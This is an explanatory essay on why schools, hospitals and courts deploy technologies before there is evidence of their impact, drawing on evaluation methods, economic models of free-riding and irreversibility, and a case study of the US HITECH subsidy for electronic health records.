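# Why Large Technology Deployments Outrun the Evidence for Them

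## What it means for deployment to outrun evidence

Schools, hospitals and courts have often put a technology into routine use before anyone had measured whether it improved learning, health or justice. New medicines, by contrast, must be tested first. Before a company can sell a drug in the United States, it must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) what the statute calls "substantial evidence", from adequate and well-controlled studies, that the drug works. According to FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), the drug's benefits must also outweigh its risks. The agency still requires a trial before sale, but it has lately relaxed its view of how much evidence is enough. Gibson Dunn, a law firm, reports in its briefing *One and Done* that in February 2026 FDA made one pivotal trial plus confirmatory evidence its default,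 after long asking for two trials.

Most software for schools, hospitals and courts faces no such test. Under the Every Student Succeeds Act, the main US federal law on schools, money for improving struggling schools must go to practices with strong, moderate or promising evidence. The other main federal programs also accept a reasoned case that a practice should work, provided someone has begun to study its effects, according to the California Department of Education. Only about a quarter of the 100 most-used classroom products met the act's requirements in 2023, according to a count by the company LearnPlatform reported in *The Most Popular Ed-Tech Products Don't Meet Research Standards* (Langreo, 2023).

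Makers of hospital record systems can seek a federal certificate, but the program is voluntary, according to *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) from ONC, the health department's technology office. In 2016, Congress removed certain functions of some software that advises clinicians from the legal definition of a medical device, a change that FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) interprets for manufacturers. Software outside the definition need not meet the agency's device rules before or after sale, according to *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), an alert from the law firm Haynes Boone. In the courts, the Public Safety Assessment, a risk score that dates from 2013, was already one of the best-known tools of its kind in 2017, while a randomized trial of it was still collecting data, according to *Judging from Empirical Research* (2017)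 in The Practice, a Harvard Law School magazine.

### The technology in schools, hospitals and courts

School devices are mostly laptops and tablets, which a school either lends to each pupil or keeps in shared sets. The learning software on them presents lessons or exercises, marks the answers, often chooses the next exercise based on how the pupil did on the last one, and gives the teacher a summary. A school district usually buys licenses for many schools at once, so one purchase can give tens of thousands of children access to a program.

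An electronic health record is the software in which a hospital or clinic keeps its patients' histories, test results and prescriptions. Doctors often use it to order drugs and tests too. Because staff work in it all day, it is a convenient place to give them advice. A clinical alert is a message that appears during that work, such as a warning that the patient is allergic to the drug being ordered or that the latest readings suggest a dangerous infection. The clinician can act on it or dismiss it. Alerts are one form of "clinical decision support", which also includes reminders, ready-made sets of orders for particular conditions, and summaries of patient data (FDA, 2026).

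Criminal courts use the technology soon after an arrest, when a judge decides what happens to the accused person until the trial. The Practice lists the possible outcomes as release without payment, release on bail (posting cash or a bond), or jail until a later decision. The judge weighs the risk that the person will miss court or commit a new crime while free against the harm of jailing someone whom the law presumes innocent. A risk assessment tool is a formula that turns the person's record into scores for those two risks, typically using age at arrest, pending charges, past convictions and past missed court dates. The judge sees the scores, usually with a recommendation, and is free to ignore them.

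### Deployment, impact and the missing comparison

Deployment means routine use of a technology on real people, beyond a pilot or test. A hospital that leaves an alert on in every ward has deployed it, while running the alert on two wards for a month to see whether the software crashes is only a test.

Impact evidence is evidence of how a technology changed outcomes, compared with what would have happened without it. Nearly all the difficulty is in making that comparison. Suppose a district buys reading software in September and its pupils read better in June. Children's reading improves over the school year even without software. The district may also have hired new teachers, or the pupils may have grown used to the test. Drug regulators face the same problem. The FDA gives spontaneous change in the disease, the placebo effect and biased observation as reasons to separate a drug's effect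 from everything else that happens to a patient.

Evaluators call what would have happened without the technology the counterfactual. Nobody can observe it, because the same pupils cannot live through the same year both with and without the technology. Researchers therefore estimate it from a group or period that the technology did not affect, as the glossary in the UK government's *Magenta Book Test and Learn Annex* describes. The estimate is only as good as that comparison. Schools that buy software early may have richer parents or more energetic principals than schools that wait, so anyone who simply compares the two will attribute the effects of those parents and principals to the software.

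Much of the information about a technology is not impact evidence. Login counts, user satisfaction and before-and-after scores can all be accurate without showing what caused any change. The *Magenta Book* (2026), the UK government's main guide to evaluation for officials, similarly distinguishes "benefits management", which tracks whether the promised gains appear, from evaluation, which examines whether the program produced them.

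Deployment outruns evidence when a technology reaches large-scale routine use before anyone has evidence of its impact. The phrase refers only to the order of events, not to the technology's quality, so an untested tool may still turn out to be excellent.

### Working, predicting and helping

People who say that a tool "works" may mean that it meets its specification, that its predictions are accurate, or that using it improves outcomes. They often take evidence for one of these claims as evidence for another.

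Certification and technical testing check whether a product meets its specifications. Vaidya (2026) writes in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* that the US certificate for health software shows a product is "secure and functional". Its criteria have included recording a family's health history, listing a patient's implants and sending reports to cancer registries. In October 2026 the federal health technology office cut 14 of the 60 criteria and revised seven more. A hospital has good reason to care about such functions, but a system could perform all of them without improving patients' health.

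Accuracy is a matter of predictive validity: how well a tool's scores match later events. The usual measure is the AUC, the chance that the tool scores a randomly chosen case with the event above one without it. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Researchers also check calibration, which means that among the people to whom a tool gives a 20 percent risk, about 20 percent go on to have the event. (The question of accuracy does not arise for every technology. A laptop of the kind that the One Laptop per Child program supplied to schoolchildren predicts nothing.)

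Whether a prediction tool improves outcomes depends on what people do with it, so an accurate tool can still lead to harmful decisions. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical medical center that gives radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so the center decides to reserve it for the patients likely to live longest. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumor is growing. Patients with slow-growing tumors tend to live longer, so they keep the treatment, and patients with fast-growing tumors lose it. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy, so the center is now withholding treatment from the patients who benefit most from it.

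Suppose there are 100 patients with each kind of tumor. When everyone received radiotherapy, 70 of the slow-tumor patients and 50 of the fast-tumor patients lived for six months. Under the new policy, the slow-tumor group still has 70 survivors, but the fast-tumor group, now untreated, has 30. Twenty more people die within six months, even though the software runs exactly as its designers intended. Its predictions also look better, because the two groups' survival rates are now further apart. The AUC for picking out survivors, counting ties as half, rises from 0.60 to 0.70.

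A useful model can also look worse once doctors act on it. Suppose a score identifies people at high risk of a heart attack, doctors give them a drug that works, and the heart attacks stop. The score now looks less accurate because the people it flagged stayed well. A hospital that monitored only accuracy might keep the harmful radiotherapy model and scrap the useful heart score, and van Amsterdam and colleagues criticize the common advice to monitor and update models on the basis of accuracy. They also prove that if a model is calibrated, meaning its predicted risks match the observed rates, both before and after doctors start using it, then it was no use for their decisions. If those decisions had changed patients' outcomes, the predicted risks would no longer match the observed rates.

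The proofs concern a simplified clinic, with one yes-or-no fact about each patient and a past policy of treating everybody or nobody. They show that accuracy does not guarantee benefit, but only measurement in real hospitals could show how often real tools fail this way. A more ordinary reason an accurate tool may bring no benefit is that nobody acts on it. A court score that ranks defendants perfectly will change nothing if the judge would have made the same decisions without it.

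### Four ways of finding out

In a randomized trial, researchers assign the technology at random, so the groups otherwise differ only by chance. The Congressional Research Service's *Congress and Program Evaluation* explains that the estimated impact is the average difference between the groups afterward. With enough people in each group, even unrecorded differences tend to balance out.

A staged rollout introduces a technology site by site, so sites still waiting can serve as a comparison. Researchers call this a stepped-wedge trial when the order is random. If managers choose the order, the best-prepared sites may well go first, making the technology look more effective than it is. The UK government says that small design choices, including the order of a rollout, can determine whether an evaluation answers its main questions.

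Natural experiments use differences in adoption that researchers did not create, such as those caused by a law's start date or a score threshold that separates similar people. One common method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in outcomes among adopters with the change among non-adopters over the same period. It can give good evidence if the two groups' outcomes had been moving in parallel for some time before adoption, a condition set out in the UK government's *Quality in policy impact evaluation*.

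Post-deployment monitoring means continuing to measure a tool's accuracy, use and harms after it is in service. It can reveal faults within days, and it covers the people who use the tool, who may differ from the volunteers in a trial. But it often has no comparison group, and without one it can seldom show whether outcomes improved.

### Evidence lag and catching up

Evidence lag is the time from large-scale deployment to the first rigorous estimate of impact. If a state gives every pupil a tablet in 2015 and the first study with a credible comparison group appears in 2021, the lag is six years. Adoption tends to grow over several years, so the starting date is partly a matter of judgment, and small differences between lags mean little.

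A short lag matters only if the evidence can still make a difference. Evidence can "catch up" with a deployment in two senses. It may arrive while the decision is still open, before the buyer has signed the long contract or scrapped the old system. Or somebody may act on it by extending, changing or withdrawing the technology. Either can happen without the other. A school board can receive a clear result a month before it votes and renew the contract regardless, and a hospital can act on evidence and switch off an alert ten years after everyone thought the matter was closed.

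Evaluations are hard to time well, even for people who try. The health economist Martin Buxton wrote in 1987, on the evaluation of heart transplants in Britain, that it always seems too early for a rigorous study until, "unfortunately, it is suddenly too late". Lovell, Barnish and colleagues (2025), in *NICE’s early value assessment*, quote the line as "Buxton's law" and describe the dilemma from their own work assessing medical technology. If a product is assessed too early, there is no evidence, but if it is assessed too late, there may be too many rival products to assess in the time available. Meanwhile, the adopter spends money on training and on links to existing computer systems. It is unlikely to recover that money if it stops using the technology, and removing the technology may cost even more, so the decision to adopt can gradually become harder to reverse without anyone having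 chosen to make it so.

One remedy is to make adoption provisional. Since 2022 the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the National Health Service on what to adopt, has recommended some promising technologies for a limited period, provided their makers collect more evidence while patients use them. The period is most commonly three years, after which NICE decides about routine use. By May 2025 it had published 21 of these early assessments, and none had completed its evidence collection. Lovell and colleagues worry that the data may be inadequate, since the scheme has no agreed quality standards and a company that collects poor data faces no clear penalty beyond a greater risk of rejection.

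## Why deploying early can pay even when the technology is untested

Everyone involved in a deployment can have a sensible reason to go ahead without evidence of its impact, even if they would collectively be better off with that evidence. Social scientists worked out most of these reasons while studying welfare programs, foreign aid and large engineering projects, but they also apply to software for schools, hospitals and courts.

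### Who pays for the evidence

Suppose a school district can buy learning software for $300,000 a year. The software has a 50 percent chance of being worth $900,000 a year to the district, and otherwise it is worth nothing. If the district buys without knowing which, it gains $150,000 a year on average (half of $900,000, minus the fee). If it knew, it would buy only good software, gaining $600,000 half the time and nothing the other half, an average of $300,000. Knowing is therefore worth $150,000 a year, which is the $300,000 fee multiplied by the 50 percent chance of wasting it on bad software.

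Now suppose a randomized trial would settle the question for $500,000, and the product will have two years of useful life left when the trial ends. The result would be worth $300,000 to one district over those two years. A district that paid for the trial alone would lose $200,000, so it declines. But 100 districts facing the same choice would together gain $30 million from the result, sixty times the cost of the trial. Even two districts could split the cost and gain $50,000 each. But each would gain more if the other paid for the whole trial, because anyone can read a published result.

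A public good is something people can benefit from without paying and without leaving less for others. Public goods tend to attract too little money because everyone hopes someone else will pay. *When Will We Ever Learn?*, a 2006 report from the Center for Global development, a research institute, found this problem behind the shortage of good studies of social programs in poor countries. It describes the knowledge from such studies as partly a public good. An agency that commissions a study learns about its own program, so some studies get done, but too few. Agencies also tend to compare a study's cost with the budget of the program it examines, when they should compare it with the value of the knowledge. Evaluations of some trial job-training programs in Latin America and the United States cost more than a third of the programs' initial budgets, but the results shaped much larger national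 programs.

The working group behind the report wanted governments and agencies to commit jointly to paying for evaluations. In 2022 the Center for Global Development's *Breakthrough to Policy Use* described "tremendous progress" in the use of evidence, though with an unfinished agenda, so the free-rider problem can evidently be overcome.

The value of a trial to the district depends on how long the product lasts. With four years of life left, the result would be worth $600,000, enough for the district to fund the trial alone. Frequent changes to education products shorten their lives and so weaken the case for testing any one of them. A trial is also worth less if the district is already confident. If it is 90 percent sure that the software works, it expects to save only $30,000 a year by finding out for certain. Enthusiasts therefore see little point in a trial, and they are the most likely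 to buy first.

The formal theory of free-riding on other people's experiments seems to predict that adoption will be too slow. *Strategic Experimentation* (Bolton and Harris, 1999) models several people who each choose repeatedly between a familiar option and a risky one. Each can learn from the others' attempts and so has a reason to wait. *Bandits in the lab* (Hoelzemann and Klein, 2021) put volunteers in a similar position and found behavior consistent with free-riding. But in these models, people learn what the risky option is worth by trying it. A school that uses software for a year finds out whether it crashes and whether teachers like it, but learns little about its impact without a comparison group. Thousands of schools can therefore adopt a product while each leaves the expensive comparison to someone else.

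### Why officials may prefer not to know

Someone who has promised that a technology will work may not want a trial, even a free one. In *Reforms as Experiments*, the psychologist Donald Campbell (1969) argued that officials typically present reforms as though they were certain to succeed. Because large improvements are hard to achieve with the means usually provided, an honest measurement is likely to embarrass the official who made the promise, and critics can use the data to attack that official's general competence. Officials are safer, Campbell argued, if they keep the evidence vague or allow only studies whose results they can control.

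Campbell called officials in this position "trapped administrators" and advised them, tongue in cheek, to collect testimonials from grateful participants and to compare people who completed a training program with people who dropped out. That comparison gives the program credit for the completers' determination and supportive families. A software vendor's chart comparing pupils who used a program heavily with pupils who barely opened it has the same flaw.

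A before-and-after comparison can make a program look more effective than it was, even when the official in charge is acting in good faith. In 1955, after a record number of road deaths, Connecticut's governor, Abraham Ribicoff, began a severe crackdown on speeding. Deaths fell from 324 to 284 the next year, and he declared the program worthwhile. Campbell and the sociologist H. Laurence Ross looked at more years and found that deaths had often risen or fallen by similar amounts before the crackdown. A more ordinary year tends to follow an unusually bad one, whatever the policy. They concluded that the crackdown did some good, but that at least part of the fall would have happened anyway. Similarly, if a superintendent buys software after a terrible year of test scores, scores will probably rise the next year even if the software has no effect.

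*It pays to be ignorant* (Pritchett 2002) turns the political argument into a formal model in which advocates of a program invest too little in evidence because a credible estimate of its impact could reduce their budget support. But the Center for Global Development notes that managers of programs at risk of closure have less to lose from a bad result, and may want an evaluation in the hope of proving their worth. A popular technology may therefore go untested for longer than an unpopular one.

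Early deployment is also tempting because praise for launching a program can come before blame for its failure. According to an essay in Boston Review replying to the economist Abhijit Banerjee, aid agencies and government ministries reward staff for getting programs running. For a long time they judged performance mainly by the number of projects launched and the money spent, and managers repeatedly used evaluation money to run programs instead.

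A superintendent who hands out 20,000 tablets gets grateful parents and good photographs in the first week. A study finding no effect might appear five years later, when the superintendent has moved to another district. The school board, the principals who skimped on training, and the vendor then share the blame. A null result also has no obvious victims, because no parent can point to what their child would have learned if the district had spent the money better.

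Campbell proposed that officials commit to solving a problem instead of to one solution. They would announce that they were trying Policy A for five years and would switch to Policy B if nothing improved. A superintendent who had introduced the tablets as the first of several attempts to raise reading scores could withdraw them without humiliation.

### The Collingridge dilemma

Technologies also become harder to withdraw as people come to depend on them. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in 1980. Early on, people can still change a technology but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they know enough, "control has become costly and slow".

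Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that people often cite the dilemma without engaging with the rest of Collingridge's work. His main advice was to choose technologies whose mistakes are quick to discover and cheap to fix. When nobody knows in advance how much a mistake will cost to fix (its "control cost"), he preferred options with low fixed costs. He treated long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialized infrastructure as signs of an inflexible technology, and applied these criteria to nuclear power, large irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle. By the same criteria, buying an untested hospital-wide electronic health record is far riskier than buying an untested reading app on a one-year license.

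Entrenchment can also be mistaken for success. Collingridge described how electricity planners build extra capacity in case demand grows. Consumers adjust to the plentiful supply, demand grows, and the planners appear to have been right. Something similar can happen when a school gives every child a laptop and then moves its homework and tests online. The laptops become indispensable, and people may take this as proof of their value even though nobody has shown that the children learn more.

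The dilemma tends to hold, but buyers can reduce it. They can gain some knowledge early by running a pilot with a comparison group, and keep some control later by signing a short contract. The dilemma is most severe for effects that take years to appear or that appear only once nearly everyone uses the technology.

### The fear of being last

Competition makes it costly to be the careful one. Suppose two companies sell similar record systems, and one spends two years on a trial while the other signs up hospitals. Once a hospital has trained its staff and moved its records, it is unlikely to switch, even if the trial shows that the other system is better. The careful company ends up with good evidence and few customers. Both companies can see this coming, so both sell first and test later, if at all. (AI developers face a version of the same pressure.)

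Buyers also have reasons to hurry. A hospital that waits may look old-fashioned to the doctors it wants to recruit. If its managers adopt what neighboring hospitals have adopted and the product fails, they can say that everyone made the same mistake, but a manager who alone refused a successful product has no such excuse. As the *Boston Review* essay points out, an institution also gains nothing from being the best at learning from its errors when its peers behave no better.

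Collingridge thought that competition also narrows the choice of technologies. Genus and Stirling explain that rivals may become so committed to one vision of the future that they compete only to perfect it and stop exploring alternatives. Buyers then choose among versions of the same untested idea.

### The case for going ahead

Early deployment can also be the right choice for society. In the software example, a district that buys without trial evidence still gains $150,000 a year on average. If 100 districts wait three years for a trial, they give up $45 million in expected benefits, more than the $30 million the trial's result would be worth to them over the following two years. This loss is easy to overlook because nobody can identify the children who would have learned more.

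Another reply to Banerjee in Boston Review argues on moral grounds that when there is good reason to think a program works, researchers must not withhold it from vulnerable people just to get a clean trial. The Center for Global Development answers that this objection applies only when there is enough money to serve everyone at once. Otherwise some people must wait anyway, and a lottery is at least as fair as most other ways of choosing who waits.

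Good reasons for skipping an evaluation can also mislead. A US program called Scared Straight took teenagers at risk of delinquency to visit prisons, and its advocates thought rigorous evaluation unnecessary. Nine randomized experiments later showed that it increased delinquency. Still, the moral objection to withholding a product from a control group is stronger for software than for most social programs. A vendor can often supply an extra user at almost no cost, so there may be no shortage to justify a lottery.

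Some effects appear only at scale. A hospital gets more from its record system when other hospitals can read the records, and a trial in one hospital would miss that benefit. Rare harms are also hard to find in small studies. If a faulty alert injures one in 10,000 patients exposed to it, a trial that exposes 1,000 patients has a 90 percent chance of recording no injuries. A trial would need to expose about 30,000 patients to have a 95 percent chance of recording at least one.

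Products also improve because people use them. Teachers and nurses find faults that the designers missed, and the vendor fixes them. A trial of the first version may lead buyers to reject a product whose third version would have helped, or to approve one that the vendor has since replaced. Early adopters can also speed up everyone's learning. Bolton and Harris found that people experiment more now if they expect others to experiment later, because their results help the others make discoveries sooner. Li (2021), in *Strategic Exploration for Innovation*, similarly found that shared knowledge can speed up innovation and encourage further exploration, which can offset much of the free-riding on other people's experiments.

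Some writers conclude that governments should not demand evidence in advance. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock describe the libertarian writer Adam Thierer's case for "permissionless innovation" in AI, under which the government would only enforce existing laws and help industry regulate itself, for example through voluntary standards. Rules can become entrenched too. *The negative feedback loop that could 'doom' AI* gives the example of the National Environmental Policy Act, the US environmental review law that took effect in 1970. The paper's author thinks the law's drag on the economy was obvious almost from the beginning, yet serious attempts to reform it are recent.

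These are good arguments for using some technologies early, but not for failing to measure the results. Treating 30,000 patients reveals a rare injury only if someone is counting injuries, and a vendor can improve its product's effect on learning only if it can measure that effect.

### When waiting is right

Whether to wait depends mainly on how soon the evidence will arrive and how cheaply the buyer can back out. Suppose the district's software has a three-year life and somebody else is paying for a conclusive trial. The district's average gain over the three years would be:

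| The district's choice | Trial takes one year | Trial takes two years |
|---|---|---|
| Buy now, cancel free of charge if the trial fails | $750,000 | $600,000 |
| Buy now on a three-year contract with no exit | $450,000 | $450,000 |
| Wait for the result | $600,000 | $300,000 |

If the district can cancel freely, it should buy now, however long the trial takes. If it cannot cancel, it should wait only if the trial takes less than 18 months. Most real contracts fall between these two cases. With a one-year trial, the district should wait if backing out would cost more than $300,000, including retraining teachers and moving data.

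An untested technology may do worse than waste money. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, consider a technology that may do serious damage in many industries, some of which could not then stop using it. In one of their examples, once pupils use chatbots such as ChatGPT, schools may be unable to reverse course, even if the chatbots clearly harm learning.

In their model, society starts with some suspicion that a disaster is coming and becomes less worried with each year that passes without one. An industry should switch to the new technology when

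gain now > μ × λ × η × loss if stuck.

Here μ is the current probability that a disaster is coming, λ is the yearly rate at which it would strike if so, and η is the chance that the industry could not switch back. The loss includes the lasting damage and the value of what the old technology would have produced. If switching back were always possible, η would be zero and the industry should adopt the new technology as soon as it was better. Otherwise adoption should be gradual, starting with the industries that have the least to lose and spreading to the others as μ falls.

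In one example, Acemoglu and Lensman assume a 20 percent initial chance of disaster, an average wait of 20 years before any disaster that does come, and a 50 percent chance of being unable to switch back to the old technology. If the old technology grows by 2 percent a year, full adoption of the new one takes about 40 years when it grows by 2.6 percent and almost 60 years when it grows by 3.8 percent. A more promising technology should spread more slowly in this model because the damage it can do grows with its abilities. In the published version, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) state this conclusion for damages that are both large and proportional to the technology's productivity.

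The delay is long partly because learning is slow. In the model, 20 years without a disaster reduce the 20 percent suspicion only to about 8 percent. If disasters took two years to strike on average, five years without one would reduce it to 2 percent.

Companies in the model adopt too fast because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt in the wrong order, since the uses most harmful to society can be profitable for the company. Acemoglu and Lensman mention disinformation on social media. A tax on each use equal to the damage the company ignores would correct this, but the government would need to know a great deal about every industry. A cruder rule that keeps the technology out of the most dangerous industries until a set date can still be better than no rule.

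The model depends heavily on the assumption, which Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge, that society learns at the same speed however many people use the technology. If people learn about harms mainly through use, slow adoption also slows learning, and it may be better to start sooner, at least where reversal is easy. The model also assumes that everyone would notice a disaster, so the absence of one is evidence that the technology is safe. In a school, five years without complaints are very weak evidence that software improves reading. Waiting is useful there only if somebody runs a study in the meantime.

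### What a drug-style approval gate changes

A rule like the FDA's for new drugs would change the vendor's incentives most of all. Suppose the vendor in the software example has 100 districts as customers, each paying $300,000 a year. Over two years it collects $60 million. If it runs a trial, there is a 50 percent chance that the result is bad and it loses all of that money. The trial therefore costs it $30.5 million on average: $30 million in lost sales and $500,000 for the study. With an approval gate, the vendor earns nothing unless it runs the trial, so the same study brings in $29.5 million on average. (These figures ignore the cost of making the software and hold its price fixed. A vendor that could charge much more after a good result would have some reason to run a trial without being forced to.)

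Requiring a trial before sale also avoids the free-rider problem, because the vendor pays for the trial once and recovers the cost from all its customers. The results come in before superintendents promise parents better reading scores or hospitals reorganize their work around the product. Rivals have to run trials too, so a company no longer loses customers by taking the time to test. Companies may still race to finish first, and each still wants a flattering result, so the regulator has to set standards for the trials.

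But a gate tempts the regulator to move too late, just as the superintendent is tempted to move too early. A regulator who approves a harmful product will face identifiable victims, while one who delays a good product will face very few, because most of the people it would have helped will never know what they missed. Expensive trials also favor products with large markets. If the trial in the example cost $5 million, the vendor would need at least 17 districts as customers to break even on average, and a product for a rare disability might never reach the market.

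Requiring approval before sale also works less well for software than for pills. A pill's chemical formula stays the same after approval, but a vendor may update its software every month, and the regulator must decide which updates need another trial. The effects of software also depend more on the people using it. An alert that saves lives in a well-staffed hospital may only distract the nurses in an overstretched one, and the regulator cannot determine before the sale what will happen there.

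Temporary approval, like NICE's early recommendations, is a compromise, but the regulator has to be willing to withdraw a product that hospitals or schools already rely on.

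## What laws, subsidies and buyers asked for

By 2018 the US government had spent more than $30 billion on getting hospitals and doctors to use electronic health records, according to *Association of Electronic Health Record Use Above Meaningful Use Thresholds*. To collect the money, hospitals and doctors had to show that they were using the software, but not that their patients were healthier. Schools and courts also bought technology under rules that required something other than evidence of impact, though the requirements varied a good deal. The hospital program, which began with a forecast, is the best documented of these cases.

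### An $81 billion forecast

In 2005 at most a quarter of US hospitals had an electronic record system or had signed a contract for one. That year *Can Electronic Medical Record Systems Transform Health Care?*, by Hillestad, Bigelow and colleagues at RAND, a nonprofit research organization, estimated that widespread adoption could eventually save more than $81 billion a year. The researchers had no national experience to measure, so they collected reports of what record systems had saved at particular hospitals and clinics, scaled the savings up to the rest of the country, and simulated 15 years in which adoption rose to 90 percent. In the last simulated year, greater efficiency saved about $77 billion, and preventing harmful drug reactions saved another $1 billion in hospitals and $3.5 billion elsewhere.

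Nearly half of RAND's estimated efficiency savings came from shorter hospital stays. *Evidence on the Costs and Benefits of Health Information Technology* (Hagen and Richmond, 2008) traced that part of the estimate to three studies. The report was written for the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates what bills would cost. Two of the studies covered a single hospital each and found reductions of 5 percent and 30 percent. The third used data from 1996, when hospitals were cutting costs anyway under pressure from managed care. RAND also assumed that costs would fall in proportion to the length of the stay. But a hospital that discharges a patient a day sooner after the same tests and surgery saves only the cost of one day of bed and nursing care.

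Hillestad and colleagues attributed reports that record systems had saved nothing or done harm to what was probably poor or unfinished implementation. One study had found that a computerized ordering system increased medication errors, and they assumed that a carefully redesigned process would avoid this. Hagen and Richmond objected that ignoring unfavorable results "clearly biases" the estimate. Suppose five hospitals install a system, and costs fall by 10 percent at two, stay the same at two, and rise by 5 percent at one. The average saving is 3 percent, but a forecaster who counts only the successes will report 10 percent. RAND may have been right that the failures were badly managed, but a national forecast still has to include badly managed hospitals unless there is reason to expect that none will remain.

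The article defined "potential" savings as those that would follow if hospitals adopted connected systems widely and used them effectively, and said these were not predictions. It also acknowledged that there was little evidence of how record systems affected health, apart from safety, so the health benefits it estimated were partly hypothetical. But a dollar figure is easier to repeat than the conditions attached to it. *Health Information Technology* (Hillestad, Bigelow and colleagues, 2005), RAND's summary for policymakers, concluded that it was time for government to "aggressively promote" adoption. It argued that hospitals pay for the systems while patients and insurers get most of the benefit. A hospital that prevents drug injuries even loses income, because its patients go home sooner.

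In *Extrapolating Evidence of Health Information Technology Savings and Costs*, Girosi, Meili and Scoville (2005) of RAND found that savings exceeded costs by a factor of five. That margin is one good defense against the charge of optimism, because adoption would pay for itself even if much of the saving never appeared. But the margin would not be enough if typical hospitals saved almost nothing.

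Five companies sponsored the project: General Electric, Hewlett-Packard, Johnson and Johnson, Xerox, and Cerner, which sold hospital record systems. The sponsorship is a reason to look closely at the work, but the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) did not base its criticism on it. In *The RAND health IT study redux* (2008), CBO's director replied to a letter from RAND that his objections concerned the analysis and how people had used it in the policy debate. Readers can check whether an estimate rests on three weak studies without guessing at motives.

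Doubts about the savings estimate appeared from the start. Nextgov's *Rand pegs health IT savings at $81B a year* (2005) reported that companion papers in the same journal issue questioned the findings. One physician expected the benefits to exceed the costs but thought there were too many unknowns to estimate the net savings accurately. Two Harvard professors complained of "hope and hype". In May 2008, the Congressional Budget Office published a detailed explanation of why the $80 billion figure was the wrong guide to legislation. Nine months later, Congress voted to subsidize record systems despite these warnings and without impact evidence.

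### Paying for adoption

The subsidy came from the Health Information Technology for Economic and Clinical Health Act (HITECH), part of the economic stimulus law of February 2009. Starting in 2011, Medicare, the federal insurance program for older people, would pay hospitals and doctors for using certified record systems. It would later cut payments to those that did not, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Health Information Technology for Economic and Clinical Health (HITECH) Act*. Medicaid, the program for people with low incomes, also offered bonuses.

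To qualify, a hospital had to demonstrate "meaningful use". *Investment Subsidies and the Adoption of Electronic Medical Records in Hospitals* (Dranove, Garthwaite and colleagues, 2014) describes the requirements. Staff had to record items such as allergies, diagnoses and smoking status, use decision support, and give patients electronic copies of their information on request. They also had to order drugs by computer for more than 30 percent of the patients taking medication. These are reasonable requirements for a record system, and an official can check them all without knowing how any patient fared.

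The Congressional Budget Office (CBO, 2009) expected the bill to save far less than RAND's estimate. It projected net bonus payments of $30 billion, which would raise the share of hospitals with qualifying systems in 2019 from 45 to 70 percent. It expected the bill to reduce health care costs by about 0.3 percent over 2011–2019. With national spending at more than $2 trillion a year, that is several billion dollars annually, perhaps a tenth of RAND's figure. RAND compared nearly full adoption with the level in 2004. CBO counted only the adoption that the bill would add, which is the relevant comparison for a legislator deciding how to vote, and it expected almost everyone to have electronic records within 25 years even without the bill.

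The payments sped up adoption. Only short-term acute care hospitals could receive them, so Adler-Milstein and Jha (2017) compared 4,268 eligible hospitals with 851 ineligible ones, according to the University of Michigan's *Program that paid hospitals to adopt electronic records delivers dramatic results*. The figures below show the annual increase in each group's adoption rate, in percentage points.

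| Hospitals | 2008–2010, before payments | 2011–2015, during payments | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible | 3.2 | 14.2 | +11.0 |
| Ineligible | 0.1 | 3.3 | +3.2 |

This is a difference-in-differences comparison. Adoption accelerated even among ineligible hospitals, which received no payments, perhaps because the software improved or because electronic records had become normal. Adler-Milstein and Jha subtract that acceleration from the acceleration among eligible hospitals and attribute the remaining 7.9 percentage points a year to HITECH. The main weakness is that ineligible hospitals may be a poor guide to what eligible hospitals would have done without the payments, because they do different work and were adopting almost no electronic records before 2011.

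Dranove and colleagues used a different method and reached a less favorable result. They estimated how much each independent hospital stood to receive and tested whether hospitals with more to gain adopted faster. They counted a hospital as an adopter once it had signed a contract for at least one of two advanced functions, such as computerized ordering. By that measure, adoption rose from 48 percent in 2008 to 77 percent in 2011. They estimate that without the law it would have reached 67 percent in 2011 and 77 percent by 2013. On these figures, only about one adopter in eight owed its system to the subsidy, but the other seven could claim the money too. Each additional adoption therefore cost about $48 million, several times the price of many of the systems. The two studies differ in their hospitals, years and definitions, so they do not flatly contradict each other, and both find that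 money increased adoption.

Neither study measured health. Every number in the table would be the same whether electronic records had saved thousands of lives or caused thousands of deaths. Finding the effect on health required similar comparisons of patients' outcomes instead of adoption rates, as some researchers later made for deaths after hospitals installed ordering systems. Adler-Milstein and Jha suggest that HITECH could be a model for spreading "other valuable technologies", which assumes that electronic records are valuable. Adler-Milstein was more careful when asked whether the money had been well spent. Her personal view was that it might not feel so yet, but would in another decade.

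The program's critics focus on what it rewarded. Some 98 percent of US hospitals took part and received $21.8 billion, according to *The digital divide among U.S. Hospitals*, which reports that the program focused on required processes and set no requirements for outcomes. The government did have authorized bodies test each vendor's software before hospitals installed it, and vendors were also supposed to test it in real use. But the evaluations after installation "were never effective", according to *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product*.

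RAND and CBO had both explained that hospitals might buy too few record systems because other people get much of the benefit. The same reasoning implies that hospitals will pay for too little research on those systems. HITECH subsidized the systems but did little about the shortage of research. One percent of its $30 billion would have paid for $300 million of trials. Payments did not start until 2011, so there was time to arrange a lottery that let some hospitals start before others, which would have produced a comparison group at little extra cost.

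In 2013 RAND reassessed its forecast. According to RAND's *More Changes in Health Care Needed to Fulfill Promise* (2013), the cost savings had not arrived and annual health spending had grown by $800 billion. Kellermann and Jones (2013), who carried out the reassessment, judged in a presentation that the quality and efficiency of care were "only marginally better (if that)". They attributed this to slow adoption, systems that were hard to use and could not exchange records, and hospitals that had not reorganized their work, rather than to a lack of potential.

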